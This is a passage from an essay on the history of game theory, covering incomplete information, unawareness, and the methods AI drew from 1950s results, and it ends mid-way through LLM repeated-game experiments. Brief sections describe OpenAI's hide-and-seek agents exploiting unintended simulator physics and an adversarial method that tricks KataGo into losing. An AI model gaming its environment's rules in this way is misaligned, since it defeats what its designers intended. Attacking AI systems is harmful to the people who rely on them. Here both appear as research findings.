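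This was consistent with their book, in which they had defended a static theory as a necessary first step. It is also a reasonable answer to a critic who wants more detail, since a theorist can always add some. But it does not help with options the theorist has never thought of, because he does not know what to add.

Bazalgette and his colleagues expect computers and Bayesian statistics to make game theory more useful in complicated and changing situations. Computers allow analysts to include more factors and more interactions between them, and Bayesian methods allow them to change the weight of each factor as evidence comes in, but neither technique adds factors that the analysts have left out of the model.

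Bazalgette and his colleagues credit Harsanyi with bringing Bayesian statistics into game theory, and his paper shows exactly what the method can handle.

### Harsanyi's types

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) considers it a major deficiency that game theory had dealt almost entirely with players who know the rules. A poker player does not know his opponent's cards, but he knows the deck, the order of betting and the value of each hand. Harsanyi calls this *imperfect* information. A firm that does not know its rival's costs has *incomplete* information, because it does not know the rival's payoffs, which are part of the game itself.

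Incomplete information seems to lead to an endless series of guesses. The firm sets its price according to what it believes about its rival's costs. The rival does the same, so the firm also needs a belief about what the rival believes about the firm's costs, then a belief about the rival's belief about that belief, and so on. With four players instead of two, each needs 3 beliefs of the simplest kind, 9 of the next and 27 of the one after that.

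Harsanyi avoided the series in four steps:

1. *Turn doubts about options into doubts about payoffs.* If a player is unsure whether his opponent has a certain strategy, the theorist puts it on the opponent's list anyway. He then allows for the possibility that it pays the opponent so badly that he would never use it.
2. *Collect whatever is private to a player into his "type".* The type covers his payoffs, his resources and his beliefs about the others.
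3. *Start the game with a lottery.* Chance draws a type for every player. Each player sees only his own type, but all of them know the probabilities of the lottery.
4. *Look for an equilibrium.* A player's strategy now specifies what he does for each type that he might turn out to be.

In Harsanyi's example of two competing firms, the lottery has four draws. Two determine the firms' costs and finances, and two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. After the draws, both firms know the same rules but not all the results, like poker players who cannot see each other's cards, so the usual theory applies.

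Harsanyi illustrates the first step with an army that does not know how many firearms the enemy has. The army can describe its ignorance as uncertainty about results, because it does not know how much damage the enemy would do by firing half of them. It can equally well describe it as uncertainty about options, because it does not know whether the enemy is able to fire a given number.

The third step requires a stronger assumption, that all the players' beliefs come from one lottery and so can differ only because the players have seen different things. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not meet this condition. Mertens and Zamir, in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, later built a formal model of the endless series of beliefs. They showed that it leads back to a game of Harsanyi's kind, and that a game with a finite number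 of possible situations can approximate any such game. Harsanyi's shortcut therefore leaves out very little of the full series.

Harsanyi developed the method in the same years that he worked for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and he thanks Aumann, Maschler and Selten for their comments. But the grants he acknowledges came from the National Science Foundation and the Ford Foundation, and his worked example is about price competition.

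### A trader with no q

Suppose a trader can stay at home and guard his goods, which pays him 2, or take them to a foreign port. Trading there pays 4 if the port's ruler has no means of seizing the goods and −6 if he does, since he will then certainly take them. In Harsanyi's terms the ruler has two types. Let q be the probability that he is the type that can seize. The trader's average payoff from trading is

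4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q,

which is more than 2 only if q is below 0.2.

If q is 0.1, trading pays 3 on average and the trader should go. Now suppose he hears that soldiers are drilling on the quay. He thinks he would hear this 60 per cent of the time if the ruler could seize goods and 20 per cent of the time if he could not. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

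The average payoff from trading is now only 1.5, so he should stay at home. He has made sensible use of what he heard about the soldiers without knowing the ruler's type.

It has never occurred to a second trader that a ruler might seize goods. He compares 4 with 2 and sails. He sees no significance in the news about the soldiers, because he has no q to revise.

A trader who has never conceived of seizure differs from one whose q is 0. The trader whose q is 0 has considered seizure and ruled it out, so he has an answer if somebody asks him about it. The trader who has never conceived of it learns something from the question alone, so an honest adviser cannot ask him directly whether he has thought of seizure without changing the game he thinks he is in. Economists call this trader's condition *unawareness*.

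Harsanyi defines each player's strategy set as the strategies he really has, together with any that some other player thinks he might have. His method leaves out the second trader at the next step, where he assumes that every player knows this whole set and writes that "we lose no generality" by doing so. He argues that a player who is unsure about a strategy can treat it as one that may have a very bad payoff. That is true of the first trader. The second would have to think of seizure before he could assign it a payoff, and by then he would no longer be unaware of it. The row player who meets an unlisted third column is in the same position.

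### Players with different trees

From the late 1990s on, economists and computer scientists built models of games in which some players are unaware of some options. The basic idea is to draw more than one game, so the trader's game can lack a branch that the ruler's game contains.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a two-player example. Player A can end the game by going down, which gives both players 1. If A goes across instead, B can either go across, which gives A nothing and B 2, or go down, which gives A more than 1 and B more than 2. If A knows all this, he goes across and B goes down. But if A does not know that B can go down, he expects to get nothing by going across, so he goes down and takes 1. A's unawareness makes him miss an opportunity rather than exposing him to a danger, as the trader's does.

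Halpern and Rêgo start from a complete tree, which they call the modeller's game. At every fork they add the mover's *awareness level*, the set of paths through the tree that he is aware of at that point. This set can grow during play, because an opponent's move may reveal a new possibility, but it never shrinks. A player who is unaware of a branch believes he is playing a smaller game, so the full description consists of the modeller's game and every game that some player may at some point take for the real one.

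A player now needs a strategy for each game he might believe he is playing. In a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, each of these strategies is a best reply in the game the player believes in, given how the others play in that game. The trader's game contains no seizure, so his best reply is to trade. The ruler's game contains both seizure and a trader who has not thought of it, so the best reply of a ruler who has the means is to seize. The trader gets −6, even though he played a best reply in the game he believed in. The ordinary Nash equilibrium is different, because a trader who knew that the ruler would seize would stay at home.

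Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game of their kind has a generalised equilibrium. They construct a standard game, in which everybody is aware of all the moves, whose Nash equilibria match the generalised ones exactly. By Nash's theorem, the standard game has at least one equilibrium, so the original game does too.

They can also represent doubts about what others are aware of. Suppose that after A goes across, B can go down, which leaves A with 3. A knows about this option but thinks B is unaware of it with probability p. Going across then gives A an average of 3(1 − p), which is better than his certain 1 if p is below 2/3. Chance settles B's awareness before play, as it settles a player's type in Harsanyi's lottery. So Harsanyi's method works for uncertainty about another player's awareness, but not for unawareness itself.

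A generalised Nash equilibrium can still depend on an empty threat, like the invader's plan to fight when he has boats. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) therefore adapts *sequential equilibrium* to these games. This stricter standard requires each player's plan to make sense, given his beliefs, even at forks he does not expect to reach.

Other theorists represented the games differently. Yossi Feinberg described each player by a list of the moves and players he is aware of, those he is aware that the others are aware of, and so on. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper used a forest of trees, one for each level of awareness. As *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) explains, a player can reason about opponents at his own level or below, but not about those above him. The ruler can therefore reason about the game as the trader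 sees it, but not vice versa.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper also doubted the use of equilibrium in such games. Players can settle into an equilibrium by learning what to expect of each other, but a player who has just discovered a new option has had no chance to learn how anyone uses it. They asked instead which plans a player could defend with some reasonable belief about his opponents. Schipper later pointed out that playing many games with unawareness changes them, because the players discover something new. After the first seizure, the trader knows about seizure and will play a different game next time. Schipper shows in *Discovery and equilibrium in games with unawareness* (2021) that such discoveries can always lead to a game in which play reveals nothing new. The players may still be unaware of a good deal at that point, since a trader who stays at home from then on will never find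 out what else could happen at the port.

### Suspecting that something is missing

The second trader does not suspect that anything is missing from his game. Many people are more cautious and assume there are dangers or opportunities they have not thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this assumption with a *virtual move*, a branch without a description. The player attaches to it whatever he believes about its consequences.

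Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which follows the tree for some distance and then estimates the value of the position it has reached. A player in the same situation knows the rules of chess but has not worked out all their consequences, and Halpern and Rêgo think their representation describes him more realistically than the complete tree does.

A virtual move reintroduces something like q for the trader. Suppose he thinks something he cannot name has a one in ten chance of happening at the port, and that it would cost him about as much as a seizure. Trading then pays him 3 on average, and he sails. But he has no evidence for either number. Seeing the soldiers on the quay would not help him revise them, because he cannot say whether soldiers make the unnamed event more likely. He also cannot take precautions against a particular danger.

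A player may still respond sensibly to the possibility that there are things he is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo note that he may put off a decision in the hope of learning about more options, and that a country that fears some unknown enemy technology may be more willing to make peace.

### The modeller's list

All these models let players overlook options but require the modeller to include them all. In Halpern and Rêgo, the modeller's game must contain every move that a player can make in any version of the game. The virtual move is an exception only from the player's point of view, since it is his placeholder for something the modeller may well have listed. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper likewise require the modeller to specify the whole forest, including its largest tree. A player's set of alternatives can change during play, as in Bateson's Learning II, but only within a list that the modeller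 completed beforehand.

The models are still useful, because often the theorist or one of the players does know about the option. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a dishonest company that relies on customers not knowing that they can complain. An economist studying such a company can list complaining as an option, but without a model of unawareness he would have to assume that the customers had thought of it too.

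Halpern and Rêgo also mention a country with a technology that its enemy has not thought of. The Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Tucker's project in 1948, was one of their sponsors, so military money helped fund work that relaxed the fixed-rules assumption, as well as helping to spread the theory that contained it. The Navy's support is not evidence that it had asked for a theory of surprise weapons. The National Science Foundation also paid for part of the work, and most of their examples are civilian.

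Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these models without removing the need for the modeller's list. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) carries over the 1953 result that a player with perfect recall can make a separate random choice at each information set. This takes some care because a player at a fork in one tree may believe he is at a fork in a smaller one. The meaning of a strategy also changes. Von Neumann's player could choose his complete plan before the game began, but a trader cannot decide in advance how he will react to a seizure he has not conceived of, so part of his "strategy" is only the theorist's description of what he would do.

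*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* goes further in one respect, because the organiser can write workable rules without a full list of the possibilities. A *mechanism* is a set of rules, such as those of an auction, that an organiser designs so that self-interested participants produce a good result. A town that wants a bridge may not know everything that can go wrong with one, but each builder knows something, and the organiser can rely on the participants' awareness. To prove that the rules work, however, the theorist assumes that chance draws a payoff type and an awareness level for each participant, and the model contains all the levels from the start.

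*Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) models a large population in which an option becomes less valuable as more people choose it and people become aware of new options as they play. If nobody ever forgets an option, awareness stops growing after a limited number of steps. With three groups of people and five options, there are 15 facts of the form "this group is aware of this option". Each can change from false to true only once, and at least one must change at every step while awareness is growing, so growth ends after at most 15 steps. The argument assumes that no options are added to these five, so it would not apply to a population that kept inventing new ones, or to AI agents that find options their designers did not list.

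## How the results of the 1950s became methods for AI, 1950 to 2022

A chess programmer can easily supply the complete list that the models of unawareness require, because the rules of chess fill a few pages and the program can reject any illegal move. AI researchers therefore found game theory useful for parlour games, where it began, and most of what they used dates from the decade after 1949.

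### Looking ahead in chess

Claude Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of a telephone company. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he chose chess partly because its allowed moves and goal are sharply defined. Besides the military uses that Wiener discussed, Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to machines for routing telephone calls and translating languages.

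Shannon took from von Neumann and Morgenstern the result that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Viner had complained that the theory couldn't determine which, and Shannon showed that the calculation was impractical. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand continuations, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

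Shannon's machine instead looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. In his example White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move. If f is the estimate, White looks for

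max over White's moves of min over Black's replies of f.

Neither side needs to choose at random, because Black sees White's move before he replies. Later programmers found that the machine could skip some replies. Once it has found the reply that scores −7, it can ignore Black's other replies to the second move, since White already has a move worth +1. *Computer Chess and Search* describes Shannon's paper as the basis of most early chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still searched this way, at up to 200 million positions a second.

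Shannon also shows that if players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw. White either has a winning first move and makes it, or has none and passes. After a pass, Black faces the same position with the colours reversed, so he has no winning move either. The proof is short and requires no calculation, but it does not apply to real chess, where players may not pass.

### Options worth considering

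People do not examine every legal move in a game, and Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later helped to found AI, wanted a theory of choice that reflected their limited information and limited ability to calculate. He wrote the first version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* as a RAND paper (Simon, 1953), after discussions the previous summer with Norman Dalkey and others. According to a footnote in the published version, he developed it further under a contract with the Office of Naval Research and finished it with a Ford Foundation grant. The organisations that supported game theory also supported one of its main rivals, so it is hard to argue that they wanted only theories that assumed perfectly informed players.

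Simon begins with the "givens" of the usual models, which are the available options, how they lead to payoffs, and the preferences among payoffs. He objects that such models have no room for unanticipated consequences. His own model separates the options objectively available from the smaller set a person considers, and it simplifies payoffs to satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide that any price above $15,000 will do. An economist would object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, but offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before he sees the next.

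Simon tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but by looking only for a clearly won position he got by with fewer than 100. (He was his own subject, and he calls the estimate rough.)

People raise their standard for a satisfactory option when good options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. In the RAND paper, Simon adds that a person who finds nothing satisfactory may start to search for options he had not considered. Flood had also noticed that people narrow their options, and Simon suggests that people might widen the list again when nothing on it is satisfactory. This is close to Bateson's Learning II, though the new options still come from a larger set that the theorist takes as given.

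In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw described a chess program that accepted the first move whose value reached a set level. The strongest chess programs instead used Shannon's approach of searching very many positions. Simon's account may still describe people better, since human brains have not become faster as computers have.

### Games that lead to other games

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, modeled games with many stages in which, unlike in chess, players can choose simultaneously and chance can affect play after the start. His model has a finite number of *states*, each with its own payoff table. The players' choices in one state determine a payoff and the probabilities of moving to each of the other states. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game.

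"Stochastic Games" gives Shapley's affiliation as Princeton University, but he worked at RAND before and after his doctorate, and Shubik counted stochastic games among RAND's achievements. The model does not refer to war, though it fits a military campaign as well as it fits a card game.

Shapley required some chance of stopping after every round. *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, explains why this helps. If no single payoff exceeds M and the chance of stopping is always at least s, the expected total cannot exceed M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s. The total is then finite, and each state can have a value. Let r(s, a, b) be the payoff in state s when the players choose a and b, and P(s′ | s, a, b) the probability of going on to state s′. Then

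v(s) = value of the table with entries r(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′).

The equation replaces one huge game with a small table for each state. Each entry in a table is the immediate payoff plus what the players can expect from the rest of the game.

The first game of this history can serve as an example. Row 1 pays 3 or −1, and row 2 pays −2 or 1. Let there now be an even chance of playing again whenever row 2 meets column 2, while any other result ends the game. That entry becomes 1 + v/2, and the value of the table is

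v = (1 + 1.5v) / (7 + 0.5v).

A first guess of v = 0 gives 1/7, or 0.143. Putting 0.143 into the right side gives 0.172, repeating the step gives 0.177, and the results settle at about 0.179. Shapley showed that the same procedure works with any finite number of states and that the value always exists. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, both players also have *stationary* optimal strategies, which depend only on the present state, not on earlier play.

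In a stochastic game, the options and payoffs can change from round to round. But the theorist has listed all the states and the probabilities of moving between them in advance, so the players only face payoff tables that the theorist wrote.

*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* points out that a stochastic game becomes a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of one agent acting in an uncertain world, when one player has no real choice. Most research on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, used this simpler model, which could include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behavior. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) returned to stochastic games, in which other players also make choices. He worked at Brown University and at Bellcore, a telephone research company partly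 descended from Shannon's laboratory. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that he wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a kind of video game called sumo, which his mentor David Ackley had designed.

Littman's program keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) of how well action a does in state s when the opponent chooses o. After every move it corrects the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × value of the next state).

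Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Littman set γ at 0.9, which has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of stopping in Shapley's model. With α = ½, an old estimate of 1, a goal worth 1 point and a next state worth 1, the new estimate is ½ + ½ × 1.9 = 1.45. The program then uses linear programming to solve the table of estimates for that state, which gives a mixed strategy.

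Littman tested his *minimax-Q* method in a small soccer game with a four-by-five grid. Each of the two players can move in four directions or stand still, and a player who runs into his opponent loses the ball. A defender can stop any predictable attacker indefinitely. Littman compared his method with ordinary Q-learning, which does not account for the opponent's choice. He trained each program for a million steps, then trained a challenger to beat it.

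| Method | Trained against | Won against a hand-written program | Won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random play | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another minimax-Q learner | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random play | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another Q-learner | 76.3% | 0% |

The program that did best against the hand-written opponent never scored against its challenger. Littman found that it had learned a perfect defence against the hand-written program by luck. The minimax-Q programs should have broken even with their challengers, and Littman attributed their losses to too little training. All four programs won over 99 per cent of their games against random play, so those games could not have shown the differences between them.

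Littman's program starts without the payoffs or the probabilities, but it has the list of states and the actions open to both sides. It therefore relaxes the fixed-rules assumption only for what the player knows.

Learning is harder when the game is not zero-sum. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending Shapley's existence result to such games with any number of players. But a table may have several equilibria with different payoffs, as Nash's example did, in which case a state has no single value to put into the equation. Much of the later research on multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with this problem.

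### Answering the opponent's past

George Brown, the statistician who had improved the ranging of naval guns, wanted an easier way to compute solutions to games. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* lists his 1949 RAND report and the better-known chapter of 1951. He imagined two players who play the same game repeatedly. In each round, each player looks at how often the other has chosen each option so far and picks the best reply to those frequencies.

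Suppose both players in the first game of this history start with their first option and keep their last choice in a tie. The column player switches to column 2 after one round, and the row player responds by moving to row 2 after four. They continue adjusting in this way. After 100 rounds, the row player has played row 1 in 39 of them, compared with the ideal 43, and the column player has played column 1 in 27, compared with 29. The row player's mixture guarantees him an average of at least −0.05, and the column player's holds him to at most 0.19, so the true value of 1/7 lies between them.

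The mathematician Julia Robinson, who had also worked at RAND, proved in 1951 that the averages approach a solution in every finite two-person zero-sum game. The method can fail in other games, and in 1964 Shapley published an example in which the players go through ever longer cycles. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's own process updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the version theorists now study, and that his order makes convergence easier to prove in another large class of games.

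Brown called the play fictitious because it was a calculation. It has a serious weakness as advice to a real player, as a UCLA exercise shows. In the exercise, a player gets √2 if both players choose their first option, 1 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. The value of this game is about 0.59. But if he replies to the average of his opponent's past choices, she can predict his next choice and pick the other option every time, so he wins nothing.

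Programs that learn by playing themselves can also cycle through the same strategies without improving. In rock, paper, scissors, if one version of a program plays rock, the next version, trained to beat it, plays paper. The one after that plays scissors, and then the cycle returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the programs aren't getting any better. Brown's remedy was to choose the best response to all of the opponent's past play, rather than just the latest move. AI researchers adapted it by keeping a population of old versions to train against.

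In one form, the computer starts with a few strategies and plays them against each other to fill in a payoff table. It solves the table, trains a new program to do as well as possible against the resulting mixture, adds that program to the table and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, a computer that starts with rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the solution is always to play paper, and the next program plays scissors. With all three in the table, the solution is to play each a third of the time. No new program can beat that mixture, so the process stops. Researchers at Google's DeepMind generalised this method in 2017.

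This makes von Neumann's definition much easier to apply, because nobody has to list all the strategies, which are far too numerous even in small games. The programmers supply the legal moves, and training produces the strategies that matter.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. It had trained partly by playing randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. In the second game it astonished commentators with a move that it estimated a human expert would choose about once in 10,000 times. In 2019 the company's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players in the video game StarCraft II, after training in a league that included past versions of itself and programs trained only to find the weaknesses of the others.

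### Regret and poker

David Blackwell's work solves the problem of the predictable player. He taught at Howard University in Washington from 1944 to 1954 and spent the summers of 1948 to 1950 at RAND, according to the University of Illinois' *David H. Blackwell* (2020). In a 2002 interview for the University of California, Berkeley, he said he was sure that the statistician Abe Girshick had got him the invitation to RAND. Blackwell had sent Girshick a counterexample to an equation from one of Girshick's lectures. The counterexample was wrong, but Girshick asked him to lunch. Blackwell also worked for the Operations Research Office, which served the Army, and had a small contract for game theory research in the summer of 1953. Although he had several military connections, the theorem he submitted in September 1954 answers a mathematical question.

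Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, considered a player who wants several things at once, so that each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. *Vector-Valued Zero-Sum Games and Approachability* (2023) explains that von Neumann's theorem does not carry over to a single round of such a game. Blackwell instead asked whether a player can force the average payoff over many rounds "to approach a preassigned closed subset", as Katz puts it in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*.

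The most important list of numbers for AI is the player's *regrets*, one for each of his options. His regret for an option is how much more he would have earned by choosing it in every round so far. He wants his average regret per round to fall to zero or below for every option.

In round one of the first game, the row player chooses row 1, his opponent chooses column 2, and the row player loses 1. Row 2 would have won 1, so his regret for row 2 is 2. In round two he switches to row 2, meets column 1 and loses 2. Row 1 would have won 3, so his regret for row 1 is 5. Under regret matching, a simple rule that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000, a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret. In round three he therefore plays row 1 with probability 5/7 and row 2 with probability 2/7.

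This works because, whatever the opponent does, the expected change in the regrets is at right angles to the direction in which they have grown. If the opponent now plays column 1, the regrets change on average by 10/7 for row 1 and −25/7 for row 2. Weighting these changes by the present regrets gives 5 × 10/7 − 2 × 25/7 = 0. For column 2 the changes are −4/7 and 10/7, and the weighted sum is again 0. By Pythagoras, the square of the regrets' combined length therefore grows on average by no more than the square of one round's change, which is at most 25. After T rounds the average regret should be no more than about 5/√T, or 0.05 after 10,000 rounds.

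Blackwell's theorem covers every target set that is closed, bounded and convex (without dents). The player can approach such a set if, for every flat boundary with the whole set on one side, he has a mixture of actions that keeps the expected payoff on that side whatever his opponent does. Lecture notes from Columbia University give the rate of approach as 2/√T for suitably scaled payoffs, where T is the number of rounds. The proof specifies how to play each round, so it is also an algorithm.

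Low regret can be used to prove the minimax theorem, which took von Neumann several pages in 1928. The Hebrew University's *Playing games with Hannan, Von-Neumann, and Blackwell* sets the proof as an exercise. If the row player has almost no regret, his average payoff is nearly as high as the best reply to his opponent's average mixture would earn, so it is nearly as high as min max. If the column player also has almost no regret, the same average is barely above max min, so min max and max min must be equal.

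Regret matching also works against the unlisted third column. The row player needs to know only his own two rows and, after each round, what each would have paid. In the second version of that column, which pays 0 in row 1 and −3 in row 2, his old mixture could lose 12/7 a round. With regret matching, he will in the long run lose no more than 3/5 a round, the value of the larger game. This is perhaps the best answer to an incomplete list in the mathematics of the 1950s. It does not help a player who overlooks one of his own options, and it does not limit the loss in any single round, so it is unsuitable when the first surprise may ruin him.

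A player can at least make his own list of options long. For a related method called exponential weights, MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) shows that total regret over n rounds with K options is at most √((n/2) log K). Going from 10 options to 1,000 multiplies this bound by only about 1.7.

Poker still has too many strategies for a program to track regret for each one. In 2007 Martin Zinkevich and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that a program can track regret separately at each of Kuhn's information sets, and that keeping all these regrets low keeps the total low. In Kuhn's three-card poker, for example, the first player might pass with the queen and always fold to a bet, while the second player bets every jack and king. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 half the time and loses 2 half the time, so it averages 0, and the first player's regret for not calling is 1 chip. The program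 multiplies this by 1/3, the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to that decision. The first player starts to call, the second player then regrets bluffing so often, and over many rounds the second player's average strategy approaches bluffing one time in three with the jack.

In January 2015 the Alberta group announced that it had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. A perfect opponent could beat its program by less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand. No-limit hold'em has far more possible situations because players may bet any amount they have. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. DeepStack, built by researchers at Alberta and two universities in Prague, had beaten professionals a few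 weeks earlier.

Libratus planned its play with a short list of bet sizes. When a professional bet an amount not on the list, the program recalculated the rest of the hand with that amount included. Overnight it added sizes the professionals had used against it. Each omitted size was another missing column, but a harmless one, because the rules defined every possible bet and the programmers had left some out to save time.

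In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. With six players, an equilibrium strategy does not protect a player against whatever the others do, so the theory explains less of this success than it does of success in two-player poker.

### When engineers write the rules

*Rules of Encounter* (1994), by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, uses game theory to study how programs with different owners might deal with each other, for instance when scheduling meetings or sharing deliveries. Each owner writes his own program and wants it to win. The engineers who set the standards for these interactions can choose the rules but not the owners' private strategies.

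One of their examples is a telephone that picks the cheapest company for each long-distance call. Suppose a call costs three companies 18, 20 and 23 cents. If the lowest bidder is paid its own bid, the first company should bid just under 20, so its program has to guess what the others will bid. If the lowest bidder is instead paid the second-lowest bid, the first company receives 20 cents for an honest bid of 18. A higher bid would not raise that payment but might lose the call, and any extra calls won by a lower bid would lose money. The programs therefore gain nothing by guessing. The economist William Vickrey had analysed this kind of auction in 1961, and the engineers can adopt it by writing it into the standard.

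Rosenschein and Zlotkin also look at delivery programs that save on travel by exchanging letters. A program might hide or invent a letter to get a better deal. They sort such problems into classes and ask which rules make lying unprofitable in each. A good set of rules should also waste nothing and be simple to run.

Von Neumann took the rules of the game as given, but Rosenschein and Zlotkin choose them, and engineers have to keep them fixed. Dubarle had feared a state that made the theory fit by keeping people from changing the game. For bidding programs, preventing such changes is the purpose of the design, but it works only as far as the engineers can enforce it. The bidding rules would not stop the three telephone companies from privately agreeing to bid 30 cents each.

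In poker and Go, software enforces the rules almost completely. A Go program has at most 362 choices on each turn, the 361 points of the board and a pass. The software rejects any other move and computes the score. The program trains by playing millions of games under the same software that will later referee it, so it learns exactly the game it will have to play. Even DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi in 2019 without a built-in model of how moves change the board, relied on other software to determine which moves were legal and who had won.

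The software that runs a game enforces the rules its programmers wrote, which may differ from the ones they intended. In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move while it held a box, whether or not the agent was on the ground. The rules had allowed this from the start, but the designers had not expected it.

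In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their first method tricked KataGo into passing too early. Human players would have agreed that the attacker's stranded stones were dead and given KataGo the game, but the computer rules counted those stones as alive. Critics called this a technicality. The group then found a second method that wins under human conventions too, by surrounding KataGo's stones in a way it misjudges. KataGo's strategy could therefore be exploited even though Go's fixed rules specify every possible move.

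Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, is closer to ordinary dealings between people. Seven players negotiate in private, then write their orders simultaneously, and no promise is binding. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which used a language model to write its messages, finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Nash and his colleagues had restricted what their subjects could say because the theory could not handle free bargaining. Cicero's opponents could write whatever they liked, but messages affected the result only by changing players' orders, and the software accepted only legal orders.

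Human poker players have options outside the rules, such as marking cards. Online poker software can check every bet, but it cannot detect whether two players at the same table are talking by phone. Libratus could only fold, call or name an amount to bet, and the software ignored anything else.

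## Language-model agents inside and outside the game, 2023 to 2026

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. Unlike Libratus, it can answer a question about a game with a threat, a joke or a proposal that nobody has thought of. Researchers who give these models games from the 1950s usually accept only answers from a list. But companies have also connected language models to computers to work as AI agents on tasks with many steps, and nobody can list everything such an agent might do.

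### Ten rounds of J or F

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models on games in which two players each have two options. Three of the models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and two of its predecessors, and the others were Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They played ten rounds at a time against each other and against simple fixed strategies, and GPT-4 also played against people. Before each round, a model received the rules in words and a list of both players' earlier choices, then had to pick Option J or Option F.

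The paper gives a total of 1,224 games between models, which fits three models better than five. At 136 games per pairing, three models make nine pairings and 1,224 games, while five would make 25 pairings and 3,400 games. The total probably dates from the preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), which covered only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 8 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. When GPT-4 met a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, it defected in all nine remaining rounds. It earned 90 points and its partner 10. If it had kept cooperating, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82.

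Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving and selfish. It is also almost exactly the plan of permanent retaliation that Nash described to Dresher and Flood. Nash, however, expected some defection at the end, and GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round. It also did not adjust when the experimenters varied the chance of another round. With these payoffs, a player who defects against such a plan gains 2 points at once and loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation is worth keeping up if

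3 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 2,

that is, if the probability p of another round is at least 2/5. A player who understood why the plan works would behave differently above and below that point. GPT-4 seems to have had the plan without the reasoning behind it.

GPT-4 did worse at a coordination game. Both players get nothing if they choose different options. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. People who play this repeatedly often take turns, which gives each player 85 points over ten rounds. With a partner that alternated in this way, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 scored 50.

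The model could recognise the pattern. When the experimenters asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it was right from round 5, or from round 3 if it was only observing the game. When they asked it to predict first and then choose, it began to alternate. They then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, which predicted before choosing for some players and not for others. People coordinated more often with the version that predicted first, scored higher against it in the coordination game, and more often took it for a human.

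Limiting the players to two letters lets the experimenters calculate how many points each choice loses, such as the 35 that GPT-4 lost by not taking turns, and run the same table thousands of times. But neither player can say "Let's take turns", which would be the most obvious solution. GPT-4 did not adopt a convention on its own, but the experiment can't show whether it would have accepted one that its partner proposed.

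### Wording and memory

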